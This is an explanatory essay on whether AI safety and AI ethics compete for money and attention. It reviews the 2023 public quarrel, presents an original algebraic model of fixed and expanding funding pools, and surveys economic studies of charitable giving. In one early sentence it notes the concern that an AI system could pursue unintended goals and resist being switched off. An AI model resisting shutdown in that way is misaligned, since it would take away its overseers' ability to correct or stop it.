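# Fixed pool and expanding pie: two models of how AI safety and AI ethics compete for money and attention

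## The claim that AI safety and AI ethics compete for money and attention

*AI safety* is work on preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it and large-scale misuse. *AI ethics* is work on the harms AI does now to people and groups, such as bias, surveillance, damage to workers and the concentration of power. Critics, most of them on the ethics side, say that concern about catastrophe takes money, news coverage and lawmakers' time away from present harms. Others reply that people who start to worry about one danger from AI will give more money and attention to all of them. When the dispute became public in 2023, hardly anyone on either side had tested these claims.

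The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, are typical of the safety side. People there worry that an AI system could outmatch its makers, pursue goals they never intended and resist being switched off, or that someone could use such a system to design a weapon. On the ethics side, the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, and according to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* she took her concerns about facial recognition in policing, education and health care to President Biden. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, investigates discrimination by algorithms, the conditions of the people who train AI and the spread of data centres. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp set out that programme and argue that attention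 should go to these issues.

The line between the communities is loose, and many people work on both sides of it. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who has aimed to work in both fields and places himself nearer to safety, wrote in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that they differ mostly in emphasis. He would also drop the older labels "near-term" and "long-term", since many leading experts now expect the critical breakthrough within the decade. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) treats the two camps as stereotypes. People's views overlap, members of each camp disagree among themselves, and both camps back many of the same policy proposals. The stereotypes still matter because journalists, funders and the researchers themselves keep using them.

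### The quarrel of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed in the first days, and the count later passed 30,000. Besides warning of catastrophe, the letter asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and automate people's jobs. The first work in its notes was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models that is a founding text of AI ethics.

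The people who wrote that paper criticised the letter, though they agreed with several of its recommendations. In a joint reply on 31 March, published by co-author Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), they wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and that it is "dangerous to distract ourselves". Their co-author Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at the AI firm Hugging Face, was sharper in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also said that the letter's priorities suited the supporters of the institute that published it, which counted the Musk Foundation as a major donor.

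Two months later, on 30 May, more than 350 researchers and executives, by the count of Goudarzi (2023), signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives the motive as experts' difficulty in voicing the most severe risks, although they were already discussing many urgent ones. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, added in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world also had to grapple with immediate risks such as misinformation.

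*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day on the website of the AI teaching group fast.ai, objected that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories really thought that present systems or their successors might wipe everyone out, it said, the executives among them should shut their data centres at once. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, dismissed the danger as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" (quoted by Häggström) and complained that people were using it to "hijack attention" from the problem regulators had to solve. In June Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, objected to a "sci-fi narrative" that drew people away from problems they could start on now. That month *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI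 doomsday when AI poses risks today", which Price and Connelly (2023) quote in their rejoinder, *Nature and the Machines*. In October Buolamwini warned that people who rank hypothetical harms above existing ones shift "the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Janet Haven, who led the research institute Data & Society, told the US Senate in a written statement that talk of existential risk "should not distract Congress" from harms Americans were already suffering.

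These complaints share a tone but make different points. Whittaker mainly argues that the danger is imaginary, while Mitchell's complaint is about whose priorities count. Only Buolamwini and Haven made claims that one could in principle check against a budget or a committee calendar, and neither gave figures in the lines quoted here.

The accusation also goes mostly one way. Häggström expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. From people worried about catastrophe, he found only an occasional snide remark and comparisons such as Hinton's, which ranked takeover by smarter machines as the more serious threat but said that society must urgently confront bias too. Häggström belongs to the safety camp himself, which is some reason for caution. That camp may also complain less because people who believe they already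 have the larger share have little reason to. Müller and Spielkamp, in a paper that cites sources as late as August 2025, still hold that the safety camp receives "outsized resources".

### An argument for distraction

Most of the critics did not explain how the distraction happens. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues did, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. The four are AI researchers and neuroscientists at Google and at universities in Montreal. They think extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, but their argument about distraction does not depend on that belief.

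The argument starts with the fact that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders must choose what to support. Attention is scarce too. The argument depends most on a premise Richards and colleagues add, that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a society's attention concentrates on a few issues. A regulator with a limited agenda will then pick the risks that everyone else is discussing. If the main topic is superintelligence, the resulting rules may fit other problems badly. For instance, limits on the open release of models might make sense against a runaway system but get in the way of rules on transparency or monopoly.

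From this they conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from bias, privacy, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers. They object to ranking extinction alongside climate change and nuclear war, but they do not want research on extinction to stop.

Scarce attention does not by itself show that AI safety draws attention away from AI ethics, because the attention could come from elsewhere. Richards and colleagues expect talk of AI extinction to distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises too, and the more attention it takes from those, the less it needs to take from AI ethics. The tendency of people to copy one another's interests is just as ambiguous. If the interest they copy is in AI generally, people who come to hear about extinction may stay to hear about biased hiring software, but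 they may not if it is in extinction specifically. Richards and colleagues grant that talk of rogue AI does at least draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they worry that such an emotive issue may backfire.

They also hold that a focus on extinction weakens work on known risks but that "the converse is not true". Finite attention alone cannot explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on facial recognition is also an hour not spent on extinction. The asymmetry depends on two further beliefs. The first is that extinction, because it is so terrible in theory, distorts judgment in a way that ordinary harms do not. The second is that controls on present AI, such as keeping it out of the nuclear chain of command, also block the routes by which a future system could do the most damage. Most people in AI safety would doubt the second belief, and without it, work on either kind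 of risk takes attention from the other.

### Replies from the safety side

The complaint was familiar well before 2023. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018), an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported often hearing that worries about superintelligence were a distraction from the "real" problem. Krakovna responded by asking which resources immediate and longer-term safety work could be competing for, and considered three.

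She saw almost no conflict over funding. Much of the money for advanced AI safety came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-making foundation. They would be unlikely to fund work that had no bearing on advanced systems, so their grants did not take money from other work. She described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She also saw little conflict over talent, because the safety field was tiny and drew different people. Those motivated by social justice would work on algorithmic bias, while those motivated by the far future would work on superintelligence. She did see a conflict over media attention. She thought coverage of advanced AI had been so alarmist that she would have been glad if journalists had dropped superintelligence altogether and written about existing systems.

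With that last concession, a leading advocate of AI safety accepted that airtime might be a real trade-off and proposed to settle it entirely in favour of present concerns. The 2023 wave of attention instead favoured future risks, and her own institute led it. Her argument about donors is stronger in its logic than in its evidence. It depends on what Musk or Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money, which she asserts but does not show, and it fails for any *shared funder*, meaning a donor whose single budget could pay for either cause. Her remark on talent dates from when the field was, in her words, "still very small".

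Krakovna also pointed to work that serves both causes, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, said that measures like auditing also serve both. The Future of Life Institute joined the youth organisation Encode Justice in October 2023 in an open letter on "both present harms and emerging threats", and its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is as much about concentrated power and human dignity as about catastrophe.

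Some people on the safety side have also given a less polite reply, that the quarrel is about the standing of two groups of people. Taken literally, the claim that one cause distracts from another would apply to many causes that nobody treats as rivals. Nobody tells campaigners against hospital infections to keep quiet because they distract from the shortage of nurses, although newspapers have limited space for both. The same people usually care about both problems, so success for one campaign lends weight to the other. The two AI causes have different spokespeople, many of whom think poorly of each other. Acting on extinction risk means conceding that those who warned of it were right and those who mocked it were wrong, which also makes each group's other views on AI more or less credible. This kind of standing is relative, so when one group gains it the other loses it, even in a year when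 both raise more money.

This explanation attributes a motive that few people would admit to, and there is a simpler explanation. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction from AI is imaginary has good reason to object when lawmakers spend an afternoon on it, whichever group is gaining or losing standing. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute, including the argument over whether resources are zero-sum, to how likely each side thinks uncontrollable AI is. Disbelief in the risk may well be enough to explain the anger. Each group's standing still affects the outcome, though, because officials and editors have to decide whom to call.

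### Two models and three questions

Häggström describes the disagreement over resources using two models, which treat AI safety and AI ethics as parts of one larger field concerned with what AI does to society. In the *fixed-pool* model, the money and attention going to the larger field do not respond to interest, so whatever safety gains, ethics loses. In the *expanding-pie* model, interest in safety makes people care about the larger field as a whole, its total grows, and enough of the growth reaches ethics to leave it better off. Growth alone is not enough, because if safety gains $10 million and the total rises by $6 million, ethics still loses $4 million. Häggström calls the matter an empirical question and cites two preliminary studies, one of trends after the spring of 2023 and one experiment, whose results suggest, but do not prove, that ethics gains.

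Much of the argument since 2023 has run together three questions that can have different answers:

- **Is the pool fixed?** A legislature has a set number of sitting days. A donor who takes fright can write a larger cheque.
- **Do both causes draw on it?** Krakovna's case on funding is a "no" here. If the donors are separate, it makes no difference to ethics whether the safety donors' budget is fixed. Richards and colleagues assume a "yes", and at times assume a pool so wide that climate change and migration draw on it too.
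- **Who decides the split?** It may be one foundation's board, a committee chair, or thousands of readers and small donors who never consult each other. Part of what Bristow and colleagues list among the ethics side's grievances belongs here: that the safety camp is better organised, recruits more students and gets sympathetic people into influential positions.

The answers also vary with the resource. The complaints are most often about money, public attention and policymakers' time. Talent comes up as well, but it largely follows the money. Money can come from donors who would have given nothing to either cause. Public attention is limited, but AI can take a larger share of it from sport or celebrity news. Policymakers' time is the hardest to expand, and a few officials choose who testifies at hearings, so the ethics side can lose its place even as policymakers spend more time on AI.

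## A formal model of a fixed pool and an expanding one

The algebra below shows how fast the pool must grow before AI ethics gains from rising interest in AI safety. The model is an original illustration with invented numbers. It covers money, the easiest resource to count.

Suppose donors give $100 million a year to a set of causes: $30 million to AI safety, $10 million to AI ethics and $60 million to everything else. Each cause's share of the money equals its share of total *salience*, meaning how prominent it is in donors' minds at the time. Let S, E and O stand for the salience of safety, ethics and the other causes, and M for the size of the pool. Then:

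ethics' funding = E / (S + E + O) × M

With S at 30, E at 10, O at 60 and M at $100 million, ethics receives its $10 million.

Now suppose safety becomes 1% more salient, so that S rises from 30 to 30.3. Total salience rises 0.3%, from 100 to 100.3. Ethics' salience stays at 10, so its share of the pool becomes about 0.3% smaller. The 0.3 is safety's share of the pool (30 out of 100), written *s* from here on. If safety held half the pool, the same 1% rise would cut everyone else's share by about 0.5%.

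The pool may grow at the same time. *Pool elasticity*, written η, is the percentage by which the whole pool grows when safety's salience rises by 1%. Since funding is share times pool, small percentage changes in the two simply add up:

% change in ethics' funding, for each 1% rise in safety's salience = η − s

In the fixed-pool model η is zero, and in the expanding-pie model it has to exceed safety's share, which is 0.3 here. If η is between 0 and 0.3, interest in safety brings in new money, but ethics still ends up with less than before.

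### A 10% rise in safety's salience

In the table, safety's salience rises by 10%, from 30 to 33, while the salience of every other cause stays the same. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Pool | Safety | Ethics | Other causes | Effect on ethics of each extra safety dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 100 | 30.00 | 10.00 | 60.00 | |
| Pool stays the same | 100 | 32.04 | 9.71 | 58.25 | loses 14 cents |
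| Pool grows by 3% | 103 | 33.00 | 10.00 | 60.00 | none |
| Pool grows by 5% | 105 | 33.64 | 10.19 | 61.17 | gains 5 cents |
| Separate AI budget, no growth | 40 | 30.70 | 9.30 | | loses $1 |

When the pool stays at $100 million, safety gains $2.04 million and ethics loses $0.29 million. About 14 cents of each extra safety dollar come from ethics, and the other 86 cents come from causes unrelated to AI. The *diversion rate* is the share of each extra dollar for one cause that comes out of the other's funding, and it is negative if the other cause gains. With a fixed pool, it equals ethics' share of the money that safety does not already have, which is $10 million out of $70 million.

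Ethics can lose a large share of its budget even when the diversion rate is low. If safety's salience doubled from 30 to 60, ethics would lose $2.31 million, nearly a quarter of its budget. The diversion rate would still be 14 cents, because safety would gain $16.15 million.

Ethics breaks even when the pool reaches $103 million, because new money then covers all of safety's $3 million gain. People who become frightened of extinction, give to a safety organisation and never think about AI again add new money to the pool, but ethics gets none of it. For ethics to gain, some of the new donors must also give to other causes or persuade other people to.

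When the pool reaches $105 million, the *level* of ethics funding (the amount it receives) rises to $10.19 million, but its *share* (that amount as a fraction of the pool) falls from 10% to 9.71%. So a falling share is not evidence of crowding-out. A rising level does not rule it out either, since η covers only the growth that safety's salience causes. If the AI boom brings in donors for reasons unrelated to safety's salience, ethics funding can grow even in a year when safety takes money from it.

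### Where the pool ends

The last row of the table shows the same 10% rise in a smaller pool. Suppose a foundation sets aside $40 million to split between the two causes, with 75% going to safety. The rise now costs ethics $0.70 million, more than twice its loss in the wide pool, and all of safety's gain comes from ethics because no third cause shares the loss. The pool elasticity that ethics needs rises from 0.3 to 0.75. The growth it needs is still $3 million, but one foundation now has to provide all of it.

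The pool's boundary therefore matters as much as its size. Each dollar or hour for safety is one fewer for ethics only in a ring-fenced budget, like the foundation's $40 million or a committee's fixed schedule of ten AI hearings this year. In a pool as wide as the one Richards and colleagues describe, most of the loss falls on other causes.

Whether the pie seems to expand also depends on where one draws the boundary. In the wide pool with no growth, combined funding for safety and ethics rises from $40 million to $41.75 million. Someone who counted only AI grants would see 4% growth and might well report an expanding pie, even though ethics had lost money and the whole increase had come out of funding for other causes, such as malaria nets and museums.

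Economists who estimate these effects have to choose where to draw the pool's boundary. Gayle and Harrison (2026), in *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses*, use an equation of the same form for American charities: a charity's donations are its share times the "donative capacity" of its local market. This capacity includes money that people could give but do not, so a charity can gain without taking from its rivals. It also includes gifts to religious organisations, which they do not count as rivals. A dollar that a fundraiser takes from a church therefore counts as new, which may explain part of their finding that most of a charity's extra donations do not come from its rivals.

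The widest boundary for the pool is a donor's whole income. *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations* (Hagen and Rattsø, 2024) models people who give only when a charity asks, and who then divide their income between their own consumption and the charities that asked, according to fixed weights. Take a donor on $50,000 whose weights are 96% for consumption, 3% for safety and 1% for ethics. If only ethics asks, she gives it about $515. If both ask, she gives $1,500 to safety and $500 to ethics. The pool is fixed in the sense that her income has not changed, but ethics loses only about a cent for each dollar safety gains, and the rest comes out of her own spending.

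If the two causes have separate donors, as Krakovna argued, the diversion rate is zero. Actual funding probably comes from a mix of separate and shared donors. If ethics got half its money from a ring-fenced AI budget like the one above and half from donors who would never fund safety, the 10% rise would reduce its income by about 3.5% instead of 7%.

### When concern spreads from one cause to the other

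So far ethics has been exactly as salient after safety's rise as before it. Suppose instead that ethics' salience rises by σ% for each 1% rise in safety's. This raises the top of ethics' fraction by σ%. It also raises the bottom a little, because ethics is itself part of total salience, by σ times ethics' share of the pool (written *e*). The net effect on ethics' share is σ(1 − e), and ethics gains if

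η + σ(1 − e) > s

If the pool doesn't grow, and *e* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.3, ethics gains money only when σ exceeds one third. With total salience starting at 100, a 10% rise in safety's salience and a 3.33% rise in ethics' bring the total to 103.33, of which ethics has 10.33, still a tenth. Total giving hasn't changed, so safety's gain comes entirely from causes outside AI. If the pool also grows, with an elasticity of 0.15, ethics breaks even at a σ of only one sixth.

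In the ring-fenced budget, σ would have to exceed 1. With only two claimants, ethics keeps its money only if its salience grows by at least as large a percentage as safety's.

σ need not be positive, and it is negative if the critics of 2023 are right. If σ is −0.2, ethics would receive $9.53 million from the fixed pool of $100 million, compared with $9.71 million without the effect.

### Models of competing charities

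Economists studied this problem among charities long before anyone raised it about AI. *Goodwill bazaar* (Aldashev and Verdier, 2010) models non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that have different missions and divide their time between their projects and fundraising. If total donations are fixed, each NGO spends more time on fundraising as the number of NGOs grows. If NGOs can attract new donors and cooperate in doing so, each spends less time on fundraising as the number grows, and fewer NGOs form than would be best for donors and beneficiaries.

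If total donations are fixed, too many or too few NGOs may set up, depending on how efficient fundraising is. Verdier and Aldashev's *NGO Competition and the Markets for Development Donations* (2007), the working paper behind the article, had concluded that there would "usually" be too many.

Aldashev explained in a VoxEU column that one charity's appeal can take gifts from another, but can also "awaken" people who were not giving at all, some of whom will give to a different charity. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly the size of the donation market responds to total fundraising. This response is pool elasticity, with fundraising in place of salience. He recommends joint appeals, such as those of the United Way in the United States, to curb competition where the response is weak, and would encourage charities to compete where it is strong.

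Unlike the share formula, their model also accounts for the time that fundraising appeals take away from an NGO's project. Two AI causes could therefore both do worse by competing for donors, even if neither took a dollar from the other.

The closest published counterpart of σ is in *Brothers in alms?*, by Aldashev, Marini and Verdier (2014). In their example, Greenpeace contacts a donor who dislikes its methods and gives it nothing. The contact still makes her care more about the environment, so she is readier to give when the World Wildlife Fund writes to her. Substitution works against this awareness effect, because the more she gives to one charity, the less she wants to give to another. A charity gains from its rivals' fundraising only if the awareness effect outweighs the substitution.

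They expect awareness effects to be large when an issue is new to donors and appeals go out to everyone, and small when donors already know the issue well or fundraisers can identify likely donors. This suggests that σ for AI was highest around 2023, when many potential donors were first hearing about any kind of AI risk, and has probably fallen since.

A later paper, *Samaritan Bundles*, by Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, adds donors who care about more than one issue. When such donors are common, charities are more likely to crowd onto the same issue, where they share awareness but compete for gifts. Whether safety and ethics count as one issue depends on whether donors care about AI in general or only about extinction.

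### Business stealing and market expansion

Research on advertising splits an advertiser's extra sales in a similar way. *Business stealing* is the part that comes from rivals, and *market expansion* is the part that comes from people who would otherwise have bought nothing. In the share formula, business stealing corresponds to the loss of *s* and market expansion to the gain of η.

In *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, Shapiro (2018) measured both effects in American television advertising for antidepressants. He compared households that lived close together but on opposite sides of a border between television markets, and so saw different advertisements for reasons largely unrelated to their demand for drugs. Advertising raised the advertiser's sales and, by a smaller amount, its rivals' sales. The market expansion was larger than the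 business stealing and lasted longer. Firms seem to have responded to this spillover by advertising less where their rivals advertised more. In Shapiro's simulation, a cooperative that set advertising for the whole industry would buy four times as much of it as competing firms do and enlarge the market by 18%.

He also shows that without controls for lasting differences between places and for national trends, the same data wrongly suggest that advertising mostly steals business.

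A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #23* illustrates the difference between level and share with what look like made-up figures. Before a campaign for Prozac, 5% of the population take it and 15% take other antidepressants. Soon after the campaign, the figures are 9% and 21%, so the rivals have more patients, but their share of the market has fallen from 75% to 70%. In the long run, Prozac settles at 7.5% and the others at 22.5%, which gives the rivals their old share of a market that is 50% larger than before the campaign.

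Some features of the antidepressant market help an advertiser's rivals. Because the regulator controls the content of commercials, most of each one describes the illness and the side effects, and viewers may forget the brand. A doctor then decides what to prescribe. By contrast, a reader alarmed by an article about extinction from AI can give directly to the organisation it quotes, so the money may stay closer to that cause. A fund manager or adviser who handles the gift has some of the doctor's power to send the money elsewhere.

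The antidepressant figures also expose a weakness in the share formula. Shapiro's *Promoting Wellness* (2022) estimates that 10% more antidepressant advertising leads to 0.3% more new prescriptions, an elasticity of about 0.03 for all antidepressant advertising. In the example, ethics needs an elasticity ten times as high to gain, yet Prozac's rivals gained. The results differ because business stealing is stronger in the formula, which makes a cause's share follow its salience one for one. Several of the studies that Shapiro reviewed found that advertising hardly changed a brand's market share.

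To include this in the formula, suppose that a 1% rise in salience counts as only θ% when donors divide the money. Without salience spillover, ethics then breaks even when η equals θ times *s*. If θ is 0.1, a pool elasticity of 0.03 is enough. So ethics may not lose even if total giving responds weakly to salience, because donors' choice between causes may respond just as weakly.

### What the simple model leaves out

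The formula treats funding as continuous, but real funders make a limited number of grants, some of them very large. In the example, a single $5 million grant would raise ethics' budget by half, regardless of what happened to salience that year. Large gifts also affect other charities. Mayo (2021), in *How do big gifts affect rival charities and their donors?*, found that charities "close" to the recipient of a big gift later received more in donations, while charities that donors saw as substitutes for it received less. Either effect might occur at an ethics institute when a neighbouring institute wins a large safety grant.

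Effects also change with time, and not always in the same direction. Aldashev and colleagues cite a study of Dutch direct mail in which appeals from different charities helped each other in the short run and hurt each other in the long run. Among the antidepressants, the stealing effect faded first. The measured effect of a burst of publicity about AI could therefore have one sign after six months and the opposite sign five years later.

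Organisations may be unable to spend all the money that salience brings them. If safety groups ran out of people to hire, donors might look for something else to fund, and ethics could receive some of that money. Evidence from other charities suggests that organisations may not reach this limit very soon. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, studied 567 nonprofits that received a total of $5 billion from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott between 2020 and 2022. Within two years they had spent the whole of the average gift and passed on 26% of the new spending as grants. A young research field that depends on a few specialists might find it harder to grow that fast.

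The formula also treats everyone's behaviour as fixed, although charities and funders react to one another. In Hagen and Rattsø's model, a charity that receives a government grant does less fundraising, and its rival collects more and delivers more services. By the same logic, a large grant to a safety organisation could help an ethics organisation that appeals to the same small donors. By contrast, Gayle and Harrison estimate that when a rival spends more on fundraising, a charity's own appeals become less effective, and in most cases its best response is to cut back, which adds to its loss.

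Large funders can offset or amplify shifts in other people's giving. Suppose a foundation with a fixed AI budget wants safety to have $30 million from all sources and gives ethics whatever it has left. If a worried public gives safety an extra $2 million, the foundation can move $2 million from safety to ethics. Ethics then gains a dollar for every extra dollar the public gives to safety, the exact reverse of the ring-fenced case in the table. If the foundation instead treats the public's worry as a reason to give safety more, it will take the money from ethics.

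## What donors do when a new cause appeals to them

Economists have long tried to measure how much of the money one charity gains would otherwise have gone to others. Disasters are useful for this because they strike unpredictably and often in one place, so researchers can compare giving after an urgent appeal with giving at times or in places without one. That comparison is much harder for the AI boom, which reached every donor at about the same time.

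In a 2019 review, Gee and Meer called the evidence on whether people's "altruism budget" is fixed "decidedly mixed". In many laboratory experiments, people who are given a reason to donate to one charity give less to the others. But participants often divide money the experimenter has just handed them among a few named charities, which is close to the ring-fenced budget in the algebra above. Outside the laboratory, the money for a new cause can come from what people would otherwise have spent on a holiday or kept in savings.

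Donations in the United States have stayed fairly constant at about 2% of income, which fits the idea that people keep a mental budget for charity and seldom revise it. Surveys are also inconclusive. Nearly 80% of American households that gave after disasters in 2017 and 2018 said that their other giving had not changed, but few people like to admit that they gave less to other causes.

### Deadly tornadoes

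*Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2021) provides the field evidence with the widest coverage. It uses American tax records to measure how much people gave in years when a tornado killed someone in their state. There were 327 such tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. Nobody can predict when one will strike, and the damage is so local that most people in the state hear about it but suffer none of it. The study focuses on postal districts in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, because people closer to it may lose income or help their neighbours in ways that never reach a tax return. It compares giving in those districts in years with and without a deadly tornado.

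In their manuscript of August 2020, Deryugina and Marx estimate that each death raised donations from these more distant districts by $2.21 million. The standard error is $1.09 million, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $4 million. Tax returns record how much a household gave but not to whom, so the estimate is for the change in total giving, which would have been zero if donors had only moved a set sum from one charity to another. The data cover only donors who itemise their tax deductions. They are about 30% of households but account for some 84% of individual giving, and poorer households may have a more rigid charity budget.

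Deryugina and Marx then used the returns that charities file with the tax authority to check whether any charities had lost donations. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado's path gained about $740,000 per death. For charities in the donors' own districts, more than 20 miles from the path, the estimated change was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Deryugina and Marx made a stronger claim in an earlier version of the study, a May 2020 working paper that drew the distance bands differently. They estimated that giving rose by over $1 million per death. After repeating the calculation on 10,000 resampled sets of states, they also ruled out that more than 16 cents of each dollar for tornado victims was diverted from the donors' local charities.

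That ceiling is based on the most precise of their three measures, which counted only deaths in the same state and 20 to 100 miles away. When they counted all deaths in the state beyond 20 miles, a measure closer to the published method, the standard error on the charities' receipts was five times as large. The published abstract gives no ceiling.

The ceiling also wouldn't apply to every kind of charity. This design would miss losses at national organisations that do no disaster relief, such as an AI ethics institute that raises money across the whole country. It would also miss losses at churches, because congregations don't have to file returns.

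State borders affected giving more than distance did. Deaths from tornadoes in other states generally had no clear effect on giving, even when the tornado was nearby, perhaps because local news covered them less or because people feel closer to victims in their own state. Donors seem to respond to a need they have heard about and can identify with. Warnings about a future AI system are a different kind of appeal, and Deryugina and Marx's working paper left open whether giving would also grow where no new need had arisen.

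Some evidence on how donors respond to need fits both models. *The Intensive Margin of Altruism* (Jaimovich, 2024) studied donations in England and Wales after the Covid-19 pandemic. In areas with above-average death rates, health charities received about 19% more in 2022 than in 2015 to 2019, compared with only 3% more in other areas. The gap between health charities and all others also widened more in the hard-hit areas, but it would widen whether health charities attracted new money or took it from museums. The study shows that donors respond to the severity of a need, but not where their money would otherwise have gone.

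### Giving moved in time

Annual tax data also don't show what happens within the year. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) uses daily records from the Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation whose accounts people use to donate to charity. The 2017 working version covers 107,559 donors who made 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014.

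During those five years the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella body for thirteen large British aid charities, launched six national appeals for disasters abroad. In the first five weeks after an appeal, donations to the committee and its members were nearly five times their usual level. They then returned to normal without falling below it. Over the full 20 weeks they were about 70% above normal.

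Donations to all other charities rose too, by 10% in the first five weeks. In the next five weeks they fell below their usual level, and by the end of the 20 weeks the gain and the loss had cancelled out. If the aid charities' extra money had come entirely from other charities, donations to the other charities would have been 4.5% lower over the whole period, and Scharf and colleagues could reject a fall that large. Total giving rose by almost 7%.

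The apparent effect of a disaster appeal depends on the period studied. The appeal seemed to help every charity in the first month but to crowd out donations to other charities in the second.

The average also hides a drop of about 5% in donations to health charities over the 20 weeks. In a podcast about the study, the American Economic Association (2022) concluded that fundraisers can enlarge "the overall charitable pie". That is right about the total, but a health charity such as a hospice may still receive less.

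Disasters create a new need, so Scharf and colleagues also examined two regular British telethons, Children in Need and Comic Relief (which alternates with Sport Relief). Each raises £50 million to £100 million a night for problems that exist every year. The telethons also increased total giving, and donations to other charities rose without a later fall, at least within the ten weeks studied. Of the campaigns in their data, these are the most similar to one on a standing issue such as AI, and the result supports the expanding-pie model. However, telethons are also entertainment on national television, and few AI organisations have a comparable event.

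Scharf and colleagues found that the early rise in giving to other charities came only from the 62% of donors who gave to at least one disaster appeal. The other 38% had presumably seen the same broadcasts, so the appeals probably did not just put everyone in a giving mood. For AI, this suggests that people who merely read about extinction risk won't start to support work on algorithmic bias, and that any spillover would come from people who gave in response to the warning. The parallel is loose, because people don't learn about cancer research from an earthquake appeal, while an article on dangerous AI may also mention biased AI.

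To explain the pattern, Scharf and colleagues modelled the "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving. In their model, a charity loses from another's appeal only if donors switch between charities more readily than they increase their total giving. Donors can therefore treat two charities as substitutes even when both gain. Scharf and colleagues conclude that donors do treat disaster relief and other charities this way, and that the growth in total giving hid most of this substitution. Their condition has the same structure as the one in the formal model above, where a cause gains only if growth in the pool more than offsets its loss of share.

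Just over half of the account holders are in the top tenth of British donors, so the sample is a fair guide to where most donations come from but a poor guide to the average person. These donors have also already set the money aside, because funds in these accounts can only be given away. A donor could therefore pay for a disaster gift by running down the balance, which would look like new generosity for some months. Donations returned to their usual level after 20 weeks and did not drop below it, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule out a slower adjustment.

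### Charity and politics

Money can also move between charitable and political giving. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, 2024) combines donation records from the American Red Cross with the federal register of campaign contributions. In one of its two natural experiments, disasters abroad gave people a sudden reason to donate to the Red Cross. Red Cross donations rose by 34.9%, and political donations fell by 18.8%.

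These percentages have different bases, so they do not give a diversion rate. The 18.8% fall in political donations could exceed the Red Cross's entire gain if these donors gave it much less than they gave candidates, or amount to a few cents for each dollar the Red Cross gained if they gave it much more. Either way, the Red Cross drew some of its money from outside the charitable sector.

This result conflicts less with the tornado study than it seems to. Americans cannot deduct political contributions from their taxes, so Deryugina and Marx would have counted a dollar that moved from a senator's campaign to a relief fund as new giving. Leaving out some kinds of donations makes total giving seem to grow, as it did when Gayle and Harrison left church donations out of their set of rivals. A study of whether AI safety takes money from AI ethics has to include donations to candidates and campaigns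 on both sides, because people alarmed by AI may well want laws more than research.

The evidence on closely related causes is thin. In a field experiment on Facebook, Adena and Hager found only marginally significant displacement between related causes. Because AI ethics is closely related to AI safety, ethics groups could lose the most donations to it or benefit from shared concern, and household data do not yet show which.

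### Aid for HIV/AIDS

Public health had a similar dispute twenty years before AI did. As money for HIV/AIDS grew, specialists in other diseases complained that it was taking funding away from their programmes. Others replied that AIDS had drawn money into global health that would never have come otherwise. The donors were mostly governments and international bodies, not households.

Jeremy Shiffman, a political scientist who studies global health, assembled figures showing that the share of health aid going to HIV/AIDS rose from about 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05, according to a comment on his work by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Over the same period, total health aid quadrupled from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion in constant dollars. Aid for everything except HIV/AIDS therefore tripled, from about $2.6 billion to about $7.8 billion, even though its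 share fell from about 95% to about 70%. Aid for other infectious diseases and for health systems grew, and only family planning received less than before.

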